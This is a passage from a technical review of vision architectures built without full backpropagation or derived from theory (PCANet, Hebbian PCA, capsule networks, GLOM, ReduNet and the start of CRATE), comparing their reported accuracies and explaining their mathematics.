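*Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback* (2022) gives a rough idea of what backpropagation adds. It tested a single convolutional layer with a linear classifier on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 63.93% with random filters, 71.10% with filters learned without labels and 72.42% when backpropagation trained the whole network. With one layer, most of the gain over random filters therefore didn't require an error signal. The networks that beat PCANet by 11 points had several trained layers, so their advantage probably came from training those layers together.

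PCANet is a weak example of an architecture derived from first principles. PCA follows from the principle of reconstructing patches accurately, but this doesn't guarantee features that help classify images. The bits, the histograms and the number of stages didn't follow from any principle. Chan and colleagues offered PCANet as a baseline, so that anyone proposing a more elaborate network could check whether the additions helped. They also hoped its simplicity would make it easier to analyse mathematically. PCANet's record is therefore better evidence of how well a simple calculation can perform than of the value of deriving architectures from theory.

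### Deeper versions

The first variants mostly changed how the network found its filters. *Kernel principal component analysis network for image classification* (2015) used a form of PCA that can follow curved patterns in the data. *L1-(2D)2PCANet* (2018) used another form for faces. Both kept the bits and histograms, so the formula for the output size stayed the same. The 2018 network used only four filters per stage, which kept its output to 64 numbers per block. *A PCA-Based Convolutional Network* (2015) instead added pooling between the PCA stages.

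*Deep Residual Compensation Convolutional Network without Backpropagation* (Alotaibi and Wilson, 2023) describes how others dealt with the growth of the output. PCANet-II replaced the histograms with a measure of how strongly each pair of filter responses varies together. For 16 filters this takes 136 numbers per region, compared with 65,536 for a histogram. PCANet+ made each filter combine all the channels of the previous stage, as in an ordinary convolutional network, so the number of filtered images no longer multiplied from stage to stage. Alotaibi and Wilson had used both ideas in 2021 to build a nine-layer version, which reached 81.72% on CIFAR-10.

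Their 2023 network has hundreds of layers, each with its own classifier. The first classifier learns the real labels, and each later one learns to correct the prediction so far. Suppose an image belongs to class A, but the first layer gives A a probability of 0.4 and B 0.6. If the targets are 0.8 for A and 0 for B, the errors are +0.4 and −0.6. The error for B is larger in size, so the next layer trains on this image with the label B, and the network subtracts that layer's output from the running prediction. No error signal travels backwards, and each layer stays fixed once it has been added.

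This 937-layer network reached 87.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 87.97% of a 32-layer residual network. On TinyImageNet, a reduced collection of 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes, it reached 44.37%, compared with 43.02% for an 18-layer residual network and about 30% for the original PCANet.

None of these networks trained on altered copies of the images, such as mirrored or shifted versions, which researchers normally use to improve performance. Adding mirrored copies raised the 2023 network's accuracy to 88.35% on CIFAR-10, still far below the 96.0% of the best residual network in the 2017 scattering comparison. Other alterations were difficult to add because the method processes the whole training set at once and would need every copy in advance. The network had also moved away from PCANet's original idea. Except on MNIST, labels helped determine half of its filters, and every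 layer after the first worked on the errors of the layers before it.

A parallel line of work by C.-C. Jay Kuo and colleagues at the University of Southern California made less progress on accuracy. Their PixelHop networks work in several stages, separating each patch's average from the rest and applying PCA to the remainder. In *E-PixelHop*, Yang, Magoulianitis and Kuo (2021) added a second round that decides between the two most likely classes. This reached 76.18% on CIFAR-10, up from 71.37% for the original PixelHop but still below PCANet's result from seven years earlier. Yang and colleagues left ImageNet for future work, and a later review, *On filter design in deep convolutional neural network* (2024), describes tests of this family on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of small clothing images.

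### The nearest relatives on ImageNet

Researchers have applied PCA to the full ImageNet through Hebbian learning, in which a connection changes according to the activity at its two ends. One such rule makes the units in a layer converge on the principal components of their input. *Scalable bio-inspired training of Deep Neural Networks with FastHebb* (Lagani, Falchi and colleagues, 2024) reformulated the calculation for graphics processors, which cut the time for an 11-layer network on ImageNet from an estimated 5,896 hours to 83.

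They used the rule only as a first step and then trained the network with backpropagation. With labels for 1% of the images, the first step raised top-5 accuracy from 14.71% to 15.53%. With all the labels, it lowered accuracy from 90.03% to 88.54%.

*Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (Hua, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the Hebbian PCA rule with full backpropagation on a smaller network. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 67.73% accuracy with Hebbian PCA and 84.71% with backpropagation. On ImageNet, the top-1 figures were 19.42% and 56.64%, so the gap grew from 17 points to 37. It grew even though this network does not use PCANet's histograms, which suggests that the size of the output was not the only thing limiting PCANet.

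Hua and colleagues then added a small amount of information about the final error. Their method uses a different Hebbian rule to decide how far each weight moves and backpropagation only to decide whether it goes up or down. The same network then reached 50.80% on ImageNet, whereas a similar Hebbian rule without backpropagation had reached 4.75%. Networks that don't use backpropagation at all continue to appear, but *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (November 2026) again reports tests only on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

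## What were capsule networks meant to compute, and what do they compute?

Capsule networks have a built-in assumption that pictures show objects made of parts, whereas PCANet assumes almost nothing about what a picture shows. Geoffrey Hinton, who proposed capsule networks, wanted them to work out for each picture which part belongs to which object. The 2017 version beat an ordinary convolutional network on handwritten digits, especially overlapping ones, but no version has come close to the best networks on large photographs. Later tests found little sign that capsule networks assign parts to objects in the intended way, and replacing the mechanism meant to do this with a plain average often didn't make them perform worse.

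### The argument against pooling

Max-pooling discards the exact position of the strongest response in each region. This loses information about how features are arranged, which matters because two eyes, a nose and a mouth in the wrong places don't make a face. In *Improving the Robustness of Capsule Networks to Image Affine Transformations*, Gu and Tresp (2019) say this loss is why convolutional networks perform badly on geometric changes that weren't in their training data.

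Sabour and colleagues also argue that a convolutional network handles shifts automatically but needs either extra filters or extra training images to cover rotation, stretching and skew. Besides position, a flat image can vary in four quantities: one for rotation, two for scale and one for skew. Ten settings of each give 10,000 combinations, and each further quantity would multiply that by ten.

Hinton proposed instead to track each part's pose, meaning its position, size and orientation. The relation between the pose of a nose and the pose of its face is the same however the head tilts, so one learned matrix can turn any nose pose into a prediction of the face pose. If the mouth's pose leads to the same prediction, there is probably a face there.

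Assigning each part to a whole, and each whole to a larger one, produces a parse tree, the kind of diagram used to show a sentence's grammar. The tree has to change with every picture, although the network's connections are fixed. Sabour and colleagues describe the tree as carved out of the network "like a sculpture is carved from a rock".

### Routing by agreement

A capsule is a small group of neurons whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length represents the probability that a particular thing, such as a loop or a whole digit, is in the image. Its direction represents the thing's pose and other properties, such as stroke thickness.

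A probability can't exceed one, so a squashing function shortens each vector without turning it. If s is a capsule's total input, its output is

v = (‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²)) · (s / ‖s‖)

An input of length 0.1 comes out with length 0.01, an input of length 1 with length 0.5, and an input of length 10 with length 0.99.

Let u_i be the output of capsule i in one layer. For each capsule j in the next layer, the network multiplies u_i by a learned matrix W_ij. The result, û_ij = W_ij u_i, is called a vote and predicts the output of capsule j. A coupling coefficient c_ij determines how much the vote counts. The couplings from one lower capsule to all its possible parents sum to one, because a part should belong to a single whole. The network calculates them afresh for every image:

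1. Set a score b_ij to zero for every pair of capsules.
2. Turn the scores into couplings: c_ij = exp(b_ij) / Σ_k exp(b_ik).
3. For each upper capsule, add up the weighted votes, s_j = Σ_i c_ij û_ij, and squash the sum to get v_j.
4. Calculate the agreement between each vote and the result, a_ij = û_ij · v_j, which is large when both vectors are long and point the same way.
5. Add a_ij to b_ij and go back to step 2.

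Sabour and colleagues recommend three rounds. Suppose a capsule has two possible parents, so both couplings start at 0.5, and its votes have agreements of 0.8 and 0.2. As Paik, Kwak and Kim (2019), in *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm*, point out, updating the scores amounts to multiplying each coupling by the exponential of its agreement and rescaling. The first coupling becomes

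0.5 e^0.8 / (0.5 e^0.8 + 0.5 e^0.2) ≈ 0.65

and the second becomes 0.35. The first parent's output then moves towards this capsule's vote, which tends to raise their agreement in the next round. Even if the agreements stayed at 0.8 and 0.2, the first coupling would reach 0.77 after two updates and 0.998 after ten.

In the 2017 network, convolutional layers produce 1,152 capsules of eight numbers each. These vote for ten capsules, one for each digit, of 16 numbers each. Backpropagation trains the matrices together with a small decoder that redraws the image from the correct digit's capsule, which encourages the capsule to record pose. This partly worked, since one of the 16 numbers almost always controlled the digit's width. But the network routes only between its last two layers, so its tree has just two levels.

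### Results in 2017 and 2018

The table gives the error rates Sabour and colleagues reported. In the overlapping pairs, the boxes around the two digits share 80% of their area on average. AffNIST consists of slightly rotated, stretched, skewed and shifted digits. Of these changes, both networks had trained only on shifts.

| Test | Capsule network | Their convolutional baseline |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25% | 0.39% |
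| Overlapping digits | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| affNIST | 21% | 34% |
| smallNORB (objects from many angles) | 2.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | – |

The smallNORB result roughly matched the best at the time. Routing helped most with overlapping digits, where the error was 5.2% with three rounds and 7.5% with one, which leaves all couplings equal. On single digits, the extra rounds reduced the error from 0.29% to 0.25%, or four fewer mistakes per 10,000 digits, and without the decoder they made no real difference.

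The CIFAR-10 figure came from seven networks combined. Sabour and colleagues compared it with the first results from convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but by 2017 the best residual network in the scattering comparison had an error of 4.0%. Sabour and colleagues explained that a capsule network does better when it can account for everything in an image, and that CIFAR-10's backgrounds are too varied for that.

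In 2018 Hinton, Sabour and Frosst introduced a second version, in which each capsule has a 4 by 4 pose matrix and a separate number for the probability that its object is present. The network groups the votes with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard clustering method, and activates an upper capsule when the votes assigned to it lie close together. *Capsule networks with non-iterative cluster routing* credits this version with generalising well to new viewpoints. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) lists affNIST accuracies of 93.1% for this version and 79% for the 2017 network.

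### The failure to scale

Like PCANet, the original capsule network grows too quickly with image size. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues calculated in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023) that its routing layer needs 1.5 million weights for MNIST and would need 44 billion for ImageNet. A larger image produces more lower-level capsules, and each needs a separate matrix for every class.

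Later designs avoided this growth. The best of them, STAR-Caps, was 60.07% accurate on ImageNet in 2019, according to Mitterreiter and colleagues. That was about three points above AlexNet and nine below an 18-layer residual network, while the best networks they cited reached about 90%. STAR-Caps also replaced routing by agreement. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published it, observed that it calculates the couplings from attention scores and yes-or-no decisions.

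*Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) attributes capsule networks' failure to scale partly to the computation that repeated routing requires and partly to the need to assign each capsule a fixed type of object or part. Mitterreiter and colleagues looked for a deeper cause and asked whether the networks were building trees.

### Looking for the parse tree

They trained 121 architectures, 81 for affNIST and 40 for CIFAR-10, with up to eight rounds of capsule layers and a front end that kept the number of capsules manageable. If a network builds parse trees, its couplings should change from image to image, because the arrangement of parts changes. A capsule's vector should also keep its length but change direction when an object turns or moves.

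To test the couplings, Mitterreiter and colleagues recorded how much each one varied over many images, using the standard deviation. They compared this with an ideal capsule that always chooses exactly one of its n possible parents and chooses each of them equally often. The standard deviation of each of its couplings is

√((1 − 1/n) / n)

which is 0.3 for ten parents. Dividing the measured variation by the ideal and averaging over the parents gives a routing rate. A rate of zero means the couplings never change, and a rate of one matches the ideal. Multiplying the rate by n gives the effective number of parents that a capsule chooses between.

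The table shows averages over ten training runs of a network with four layers of 16 capsules and a final layer of ten.

| Layer | Live capsules | Routing rate | Effective number of parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 0.30 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 0.25 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 0.38 | 3.78 |
| Final | 10.0 | – | – |

Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that routing in the middle layers is almost static, so that an active capsule's parent is mostly settled in advance. But their routing rates for the middle layers are close to the rate in the first layer, so the number of parents may fall mainly because so few live capsules are left to choose from. In a CIFAR-10 network with 32 capsules per layer, only six were alive in the third and fourth layers. Either way, a capsule with fewer than two effective parents can't represent many different arrangements of parts.

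The first layer, at the bottom of the tree, was no better. All 16 of its capsules were active for every image, but a capsule that represents a loop should be inactive when the digit is a 1.

The capsules' lengths also varied with viewpoint, although they were meant to stay the same. Mitterreiter and colleagues measured the correlation between the lengths on original images and those on altered copies, which should be one. The correlation fell as they rotated, skewed, scaled or shifted the images further, both in every intermediate layer they examined and in the original 2017 design.

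### Dead capsules

A dead capsule has a length close to zero for every image. If L is the training error, backpropagation calculates

∂L/∂W_ij = (∂L/∂û_ij) · u_i

∂L/∂u_i = Σ_j (∂L/∂û_ij) · W_ij

The first line means that a matrix changes in proportion to the output of the capsule it acts on. The second means that the error signal reaching the capsule is proportional to its matrices. If the output and the matrices are both small, training hardly changes either, and the capsule never recovers. The final layer avoids this problem because the training error depends directly on the lengths of its capsules.

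This is a better explanation of why dead capsules stay dead than of why they die. Mitterreiter and colleagues compare routing with attention, and the comparison suggests a reason capsules die. In attention, the fractions used to update each token sum to one, so every token receives a full share of information. But in routing, the fractions leaving each lower capsule sum to one, so an upper capsule may receive almost nothing.

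Dead capsules make deeper capsule networks less accurate. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy was 79% with two routing layers, 69% with four and 43% with six. Chen and Crandall (2018), in *Generalized Capsule Networks with Trainable Routing Procedure*, had already found that stacked capsule layers stopped learning properly, and *Adaptive Routing Between Capsules* (2019) had attributed the problem to vanishing gradients caused by the routing algorithm.

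Changing the routing method does not solve the problem. *Vanishing Activations* (Everett, Zhong and Leontidis, 2023) tested EM routing and two later methods with one to ten additional capsule layers on five datasets. Deeper networks had more dead capsules and usually lower accuracy. In a ten-layer EM network trained to distinguish ten breeds of dog, some capsules were active after the first pass through the training images, but all were dead after the fiftieth. Its accuracy was 11.9%, barely better than guessing. Extra layers did the least damage to self-routing, which learns to predict the couplings directly instead of clustering votes, but they did not improve it.

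### Removing the routing

Paik and colleagues put capsules on top of a 34-layer residual network and compared five routing algorithms with two alternatives, making all the couplings equal or making them slightly random. On CIFAR-10, the 2017 algorithm was 88.41% accurate with three rounds of routing and 90.86% with equal couplings. EM routing reached 92.56%, compared with 93.03% with equal couplings. Only one of the five algorithms did better than both alternatives on CIFAR-10, by less than a quarter of a percentage point, and none did on smallNORB.

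Routing did not help even with a two-layer front end, which is less likely than a powerful residual network to hide its benefits. After ten rounds, most couplings were close to zero and a few were close to one, as in the worked example, so routing assigned parts to wholes with too much certainty. Paik and colleagues also found that regrouping the neurons into arbitrary capsules did not harm learning. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the numbers in a capsule together describe one object.

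Mitterreiter and colleagues write that equal couplings work better than routing. On affNIST, equal couplings did better in all 21 networks for which they list both results. But on CIFAR-10, routing did as well or better in all 21 cases they list.

Gu and colleagues examined the components of the 2017 network more thoroughly. For the affNIST comparison, they stopped training each network at about the same accuracy on ordinary digits.

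| Network | Weights | affNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional baseline from 2017 | 35.4 million | 66% |
| Capsule network from 2017 | 13.5 million | 79% |
| The same without routing | 13.5 million | 81.8% |
| Without routing, and with shared matrices | 7.5 million | 93.2% |
| Convolutional network with average pooling | 5.3 million | 94.1% |

The best network in the table averages each feature over the whole image, which discards positions even more completely than max-pooling does. The original baseline had no such averaging layer, which made capsules look better than they were. The improved capsule network in the fourth row works much like the best network, because sharing the matrices and removing the routing turns its last stage into a form of average pooling.

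Tests on overlapping digits give more support to the argument against pooling. Routing raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.3%, and the capsule network clearly beat the network with average pooling, which mixes the two digits together. But a convolutional network with larger filters and no average pooling reached 97.1%, against 95.2% for the capsule network. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no single convolutional network beat the capsule network on every task.

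Other negative results are weaker evidence. Nair, Doshi and Keselj (2021), in *Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks*, found that distorting the images hurt a capsule network more than it hurt AlexNet, but they warn that their code differed from the original design.

### The defence, and recent capsule networks

In 2017, Sabour and colleagues expected capsules to start slowly, as recurrent networks for speech recognition had at the beginning of the century, when they needed many small improvements before they could beat a mature technology. Everett and colleagues still see promise, noting that capsule networks lead on some small tests of unseen viewpoints. They suggest borrowing remedies that made other deep networks trainable, such as shortcuts between layers, but note that other researchers had already tried such shortcuts in capsule networks. With the shortcuts, extra layers did less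 damage but still did not raise accuracy.

Work on capsules continues on a modest scale. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) identifies the quantity that the 2017 algorithm minimises and proves that it converges, but couplings that converge to zero or one can still be wrong. *MSPCaps* (2025) adds a new routing method to a residual network and reports the best results among capsule networks, which is a narrower claim than beating convolutional networks or transformers. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) combines several capsule networks, each correcting the errors of those before it, and gives their good performance on small datasets as the reason for using them.

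### GLOM and the value of part-whole trees

The experiments are evidence against these implementations, but they don't show whether a network that did form correct part-whole trees would recognise objects better. In 2021 Hinton moved on to a different design, GLOM, which has no routing. Each location in the image has a column of vectors, one for each level of the hierarchy, and the levels and neighbouring locations repeatedly adjust one another. In a picture of a face, locations on the nose should settle on the same vector at the level of parts, and all locations on the face should share a vector at the level above. These "islands of agreement" would form the tree, so the network wouldn't need to reserve a capsule for each kind of object.

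GLOM began as a proposal without a working system. Several later models borrow from it, but Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM*, say that an implementation has remained elusive. They criticize capsule routing for passing noisy assignments from layer to layer, and argue that training on vast amounts of data only hides such problems. Their design represents the link between a part and its whole as a fixed angle between two vectors. They have left quantitative results for a later paper, so it is too early to judge the design.

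*Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a hierarchy helps. It used slot attention, which summarises an image in a small number of vectors called slots, ideally one per object. One version found objects first and then the parts within them, and another found parts first and grouped them into objects. A language model then used the slots to answer questions about the images.

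The objects-first version answered 48.41% of the questions correctly, compared with 47.45% for seven ordinary slots. But 35 ordinary slots, the same number as in the hierarchical version, reached 48.09%. Much of the gain therefore came from having more slots. The parts-first version reached only 47.46%. Image features that had not gone through slots did best, with 49.28%.

The two versions' hierarchies located only about 2% of the parts that people had marked in a separate set of photographs. For less than 1% of the marked parts, the network found both the part and a matching object, and it nearly always linked these correctly. The experiment therefore shows little benefit from adding levels to a network, but it can't show how much an accurate hierarchy would help.

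Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained the slots to reconstruct image features, but this goal doesn't determine which tree is correct. A chair could be treated as one object, as a back, seat and legs, or as many small surfaces. They think still images alone probably provide too little information to settle the choice, and suggest adding video or language.

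## How does ReduNet build a whole network from one formula, and how well does it work?

Unlike capsule networks, which had no formula for what counts as a correct assignment of parts to wholes, ReduNet starts from a formula that scores how well a set of vectors separates the classes in the data. Each step of an algorithm that raises this score becomes a layer, and the algorithm also determines nearly all the weights. On MNIST in 2021, a ReduNet built from 500 images classified 89.8% of the test digits correctly, and one built from 5,000 images using scattering features reached 97.95%. ReduNet's inventors reported no accuracy for CIFAR-10. A version from August 2026 needs far fewer layers, but its tests still use images of only 32 by 32 pixels.

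### The coding rate

Suppose a network has turned m images into m vectors of d numbers each, and let these vectors be the columns of a matrix Z. The coding rate estimates how much storage each vector needs if the stored copy may have an average squared error of ε²:

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/(mε²)) ZZᵀ)

I is the identity matrix, and det is the determinant, which measures volume. Chan, Yu and colleagues explain the formula by imagining that the region the vectors occupy is packed with small balls, whose size depends on the permitted error. Storing a vector means recording which ball it is in, and the information needed is the logarithm of the number of balls. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

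Each direction in which the vectors vary adds to the coding rate, but because of the logarithm, extra spread in the same direction adds less and less. The coding rate is therefore higher when the vectors are spread evenly over many directions than when they are concentrated in a few. All the vectors must have length one, because otherwise making them longer would raise the network's score.

Rate reduction is the coding rate of all the data minus the weighted average of the rates of the separate classes. If class j has m_j vectors, which form the matrix Z_j, then

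ΔR = R(Z) − Σ_j (m_j/m) R(Z_j)

Maximising the first term spreads the whole set over as many directions as possible, while minimising the second confines each class to a few of them. Both can happen only if different classes use different directions.

For example, take vectors of two numbers and set ε² to 0.5, so that d/ε² is 4. Half the examples belong to class A and have the vector (1, 0), and half belong to class B and have (0, 1). The whole set is spread equally over two directions, while each class lies in only one:

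R(Z) = ½ log((1 + 4 × ½)(1 + 4 × ½)) = ½ log 9 = 1.099

R(Z_A) = R(Z_B) = ½ log((1 + 4)(1 + 0)) = ½ log 5 = 0.805

The rate reduction is 1.099 − 0.805 = 0.294 nats. If both classes had the vector (1, 0), the coding rate of the whole set would also be 0.805, and the rate reduction would be zero. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) prove a general bound that gives 0.294 as the highest possible rate reduction in this case.

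The vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) also score zero, because reversing a vector does not change ZZᵀ. The formula separates lines and planes through the origin, so it treats two clusters on the same line as one. In a simulation by Chan, Yu and colleagues, ReduNet merged two such clusters.

A compact class in this sense still has some spread. Chan, Yu and colleagues prove that, with enough room and a small enough permitted error, the score is highest when the classes are at right angles to each other and each has as many dimensions as it is allowed. For ten simulated classes at right angles in a space of 128 dimensions, they calculated a score of 20.70 when each class had one dimension and 116.63 when each had twelve. Ordinary training tends to squeeze each class towards a single point. Chan, Yu and colleagues wanted to keep the variety within a class because it may record several differences from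 other classes, such as an apple's shape and leaves as well as its colour.

### One layer as one step uphill

To get an architecture from this formula, Chan, Yu and colleagues used gradient ascent. They calculated the direction in which moving each vector would raise ΔR fastest, moved it a little way, and repeated the process. The calculation needs one matrix for the whole dataset and one for each class:

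E = α(I + αZZᵀ)⁻¹, where α = d/(mε²)

C_j = α_j(I + α_j Z_jZ_jᵀ)⁻¹, where α_j = d/(m_jε²)

A vector z in class j moves to

z + η(Ez − (m_j/m) C_j z)

where η is the step size. The network then rescales the result to length one.

E shrinks the parts of z that lie in directions the data use heavily and leaves the other parts relatively large. Adding Ez therefore pushes the vectors into little-used directions and expands the set. C_j does the same with the directions that class j uses heavily, so C_j z is mostly the part of z outside its class's main directions. Subtracting it compresses the class.

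For one example from each of two classes, with vectors 60° apart and ε² again 0.5, the rate reduction is 0.235. One step with η = 0.5 moves the vectors to about 71° apart and raises the rate reduction to 0.270. Further steps bring them closer to a right angle, where the rate reduction reaches its maximum of 0.294.

A new image has no label, so the network can't tell which C_j to apply. It estimates the answer from the C_j themselves, since C_j z is short if z fits class j and long if it doesn't:

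π_j = exp(−λ‖C_j z‖) / Σ_k exp(−λ‖C_k z‖)

The π_j sum to one, and a large λ gives nearly all the weight to the best-fitting class. The complete layer is

z + η(Ez − Σ_j (m_j/m) π_j C_j z), rescaled to length one

The estimate of class membership is the main non-linear step. Chan, Yu and colleagues chose this function mostly because it is simple, and they note that others would work. The z at the front is the same shortcut that Kaiming He and colleagues added to residual networks. In ReduNet it follows from the derivation, because each step of gradient ascent starts from the current position.

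The builder calculates E and the C_j from the labelled training vectors, passes those vectors through the new layer, and repeats the process with the output. Each round adds one layer, and the builder can stop when the score stops rising. A final classifier assigns each image to the class whose directions fit its vector best.

### Where the convolutions come from

Nothing so far makes the network ignore shifts. Chan, Yu and colleagues added this property by placing every shifted copy of a training example in the same class as the original. Numbers shifted off one end return at the other, so the copies of the signal (a, b, c) are (c, a, b) and (b, c, a). Written side by side as columns, the signal and its copies form a circulant matrix, in which each column is the previous one shifted down one place. Sums, products and inverses of circulant matrices are also circulant, so E and every C_j are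 too. Multiplying by a circulant matrix means sliding one filter along the signal, which is convolution.

However, the shifted copies of a single signal usually span the entire space. Every class then fills all the directions, and ΔR cannot separate them. Chan, Yu and colleagues therefore first pass the signal through several filters, which gives it several channels, and set weak and negative responses to zero. This helps if each class is made from a few characteristic patterns, because different classes then trigger different filters. The matrix inverse in E mixes all the channels, so the result is a multichannel convolution like those in ordinary convolutional networks. For images, the same argument gives two-dimensional convolutions.

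ReduNet only partly matches standard practice. Its derived filters can be as large as the image and wrap around the image's edges, whereas a residual network mostly uses filters of 3 by 3 pixels. The formula also does not provide the first set of filters, which Chan, Yu and colleagues picked at random in most of the experiments.

### ReduNet's own results

Chan, Yu and colleagues said they wanted to verify the design rather than set records. The table shows their results on MNIST for networks built without backpropagation. The first two rows use only 100 test images, and the others use all 10,000.

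| First stage | Training images | Layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random filters, rotation-invariant | 100 | 40 | 61.0% |
| Random filters, shift-invariant | 100 | 25 | 84.0% |
| Random filters, shift-invariant | 500 | 30 | 89.8% |
| Random filters, 441 features | 5,000 | 150 | 92.25% |
| Scattering, 441 features | 5,000 | 150 | 97.34% |
| Random filters, 1,737 features | 5,000 | 50 | 90.61% |
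| Scattering, 1,737 features | 5,000 | 50 | 97.95% |

The invariance worked as intended. The shift-invariant network in the second row was 83.8% accurate on shifted copies of the test digits, almost the same as on the originals. But that accuracy was modest. With 300 training images, Bruna and Mallat's scattering network had reached 95.3% and their convolutional baseline 92.8%, both higher than ReduNet's accuracy with 500. ReduNet's task was harder in one respect, because it had to treat every wrapped-around shift of a digit as the same digit.

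Replacing ReduNet's random filters with scattering improved accuracy by 1.6 to 7.8 percentage points in all six pairs that Chan, Yu and colleagues tried. They conclude that ReduNet and scattering complement each other. But the comparison did not include a classifier that used scattering features without ReduNet layers, so it does not show how much those layers contributed.

Chan, Yu and colleagues also took the network built with 500 images, added an ordinary final layer, and trained everything with backpropagation on all 60,000 MNIST training images. Accuracy rose from 89.8% to 97.8%, though part of that gain must come from the extra data. The same architecture trained from random weights reached 93.2%, so the constructed weights were a useful starting point.

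On CIFAR-10, a 4,000-layer ReduNet was built from all 50,000 training images, using scattering features reduced to 128 numbers. Its rate reduction was at most 46.4, and its accuracy was not reported. An 18-layer residual network trained to maximise the same quantity reached 48.6, so the architecture found by trial and error was better at optimising the formula from which ReduNet was derived.

### The same formula with an ordinary network

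The best-known accuracy figures in the ReduNet paper come from residual networks trained by backpropagation to maximise rate reduction, so they provide evidence about the objective but little about the derived architecture. In the main experiment, an 18-layer residual network trained this way was 92.2% accurate on CIFAR-10. When Chan, Yu and colleagues randomly corrupted half of the training labels, it still reached 84.3%, while the same network with the usual objective reached 60.3%. Halving the number of images it processed at a time, from 1,000 to 500, cut its accuracy from 92.2% to 82.3%.

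A network can score highly without learning the right thing. Zhou and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network for rate reduction on Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training photographs appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The network was 46.84% accurate on test images with the opposite backgrounds, which is worse than guessing, and 10.90% accurate for waterbirds on land.

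The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. If the background always matched the label in training, a network that used only the background could put water scenes at (1, 0) and land scenes at (0, 1) and achieve the full 0.294. Swapping the backgrounds would then make every prediction wrong. Deriving the objective from compression does not remove this difficulty, which other training objectives also face because the background predicts the training labels almost as well as the bird does.

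### Practical limits

Every layer needs one matrix inverse for the whole dataset and one for each class. With k classes, L layers and vectors of n numbers, the computation grows as (k + 1)Ln³, according to Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) in *A Simple but Accurate Approximation for Multivariate Gaussian Rate-Distortion Function*. They therefore used PCA to reduce each MNIST image from 784 pixels to as few as 87 numbers, at which point each inverse takes less than 1/700 of the computation.

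In the shift-invariant version, a Fourier transform reduces the computation by splitting each large matrix inverse into small ones, one for each frequency. For a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit with 16 channels, this means inverting 784 matrices of 16 by 16 instead of one matrix of 12,544 by 12,544.

Even so, the network has to store the results, and the storage needed grows with the number of classes. The shift-invariant network built from 100 digits had 75 channels, so each of its layers contained about 49 million numbers. For images of 224 by 224 pixels and ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a layer with the same number of channels would contain about 280 billion numbers, whereas an entire 18-layer residual network has 11.7 million weights.

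ReduNet also depends heavily on its training sample, because it calculates every matrix directly from the training vectors. The rotation-invariant network classified all 100 of its training images correctly but only 61% of new ones. Chan, Yu and colleagues expect the basic design to work when each class is already close to a flat subspace or a single bell-shaped cloud, but acknowledge that real image classes are much more complicated.

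Mistakes can also build up from layer to layer. If an early layer assigns a new image to the wrong class, it moves its vector towards the wrong subspace, and the next layer starts from there. The construction never compares the network's final predictions with the labels, so it can't adjust the early layers to correct these mistakes. The improvement from backpropagation on MNIST suggests that such adjustments matter.

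### Later versions

AR-ReduNet, a 2025 variant by Huang and colleagues, corrects the coding rate formula. The original formula is accurate only when the permitted error is small. In the example with two perpendicular classes, it gives 1.099 nats, but the exact rate for a Gaussian distribution with the same spread is 0.693. AR-ReduNet multiplies the identity matrix in the formula by a number between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every layer, once for the whole dataset and once for each class. In the example this number is zero, so the formula gives 0.693.

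Huang and colleagues compared 1,000-layer versions of AR-ReduNet and the original ReduNet on MNIST. At the same permitted error, AR-ReduNet was more accurate, and its features for similar digits, such as 4 and 9, overlapped less. AR-ReduNet still needed all the matrix inverses.

A year later, the same group addressed the network's depth in *Lightweight Adaptive ReduNet via Hyperspherical Manifold Learning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the original network moves each vector in a straight line and then rescales it to length one, which wastes part of the step. Their LA-ReduNet instead rotates each vector by a controlled angle and stops moving it once the remaining gain is small. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, another collection of small photographs, the score settled after about 35 layers, compared with about 1,000 for ReduNet. Its layers needed about 1/29 as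 much storage, with comparable or better accuracy.

Accuracy levelled off even sooner, after five to ten layers. The remaining 25 or so layers kept raising the rate reduction but not the accuracy, so optimising the formula more thoroughly seems unlikely to close the gap with trained networks. Other groups have applied ReduNet to radar signals and chromosome images. Several of its inventors moved on to its successor, CRATE.

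## What happened when the derived transformer CRATE was scaled up?

CRATE keeps ReduNet's goal of compression but learns its weights through end-to-end training, so it does not need ReduNet's enormous stored matrices. In 2023 its accuracy on ImageNet levelled off at about 71%. A year later a revised version, CRATE-α, reached 85.1%, helped by pretraining on more images and by three changes that made it more like a standard transformer. A separate analysis found that CRATE's attention step, taken literally, increases the quantity it was derived to reduce. Correcting the error improved accuracy, but changes with no basis in the theory improved it more.

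### Sparse rate reduction

ReduNet compares whole images and needs their labels. CRATE works on the N tokens of a single image, each a vector of d numbers, which are the columns of the matrix Z. In place of classes it has K subspaces of p dimensions each. The columns of the matrix U_k are the directions of subspace k, so U_kᵀZ describes the part of every token that lies in that subspace. The network should maximise

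R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀, where Rᶜ(Z) = Σ_k R(U_kᵀZ)

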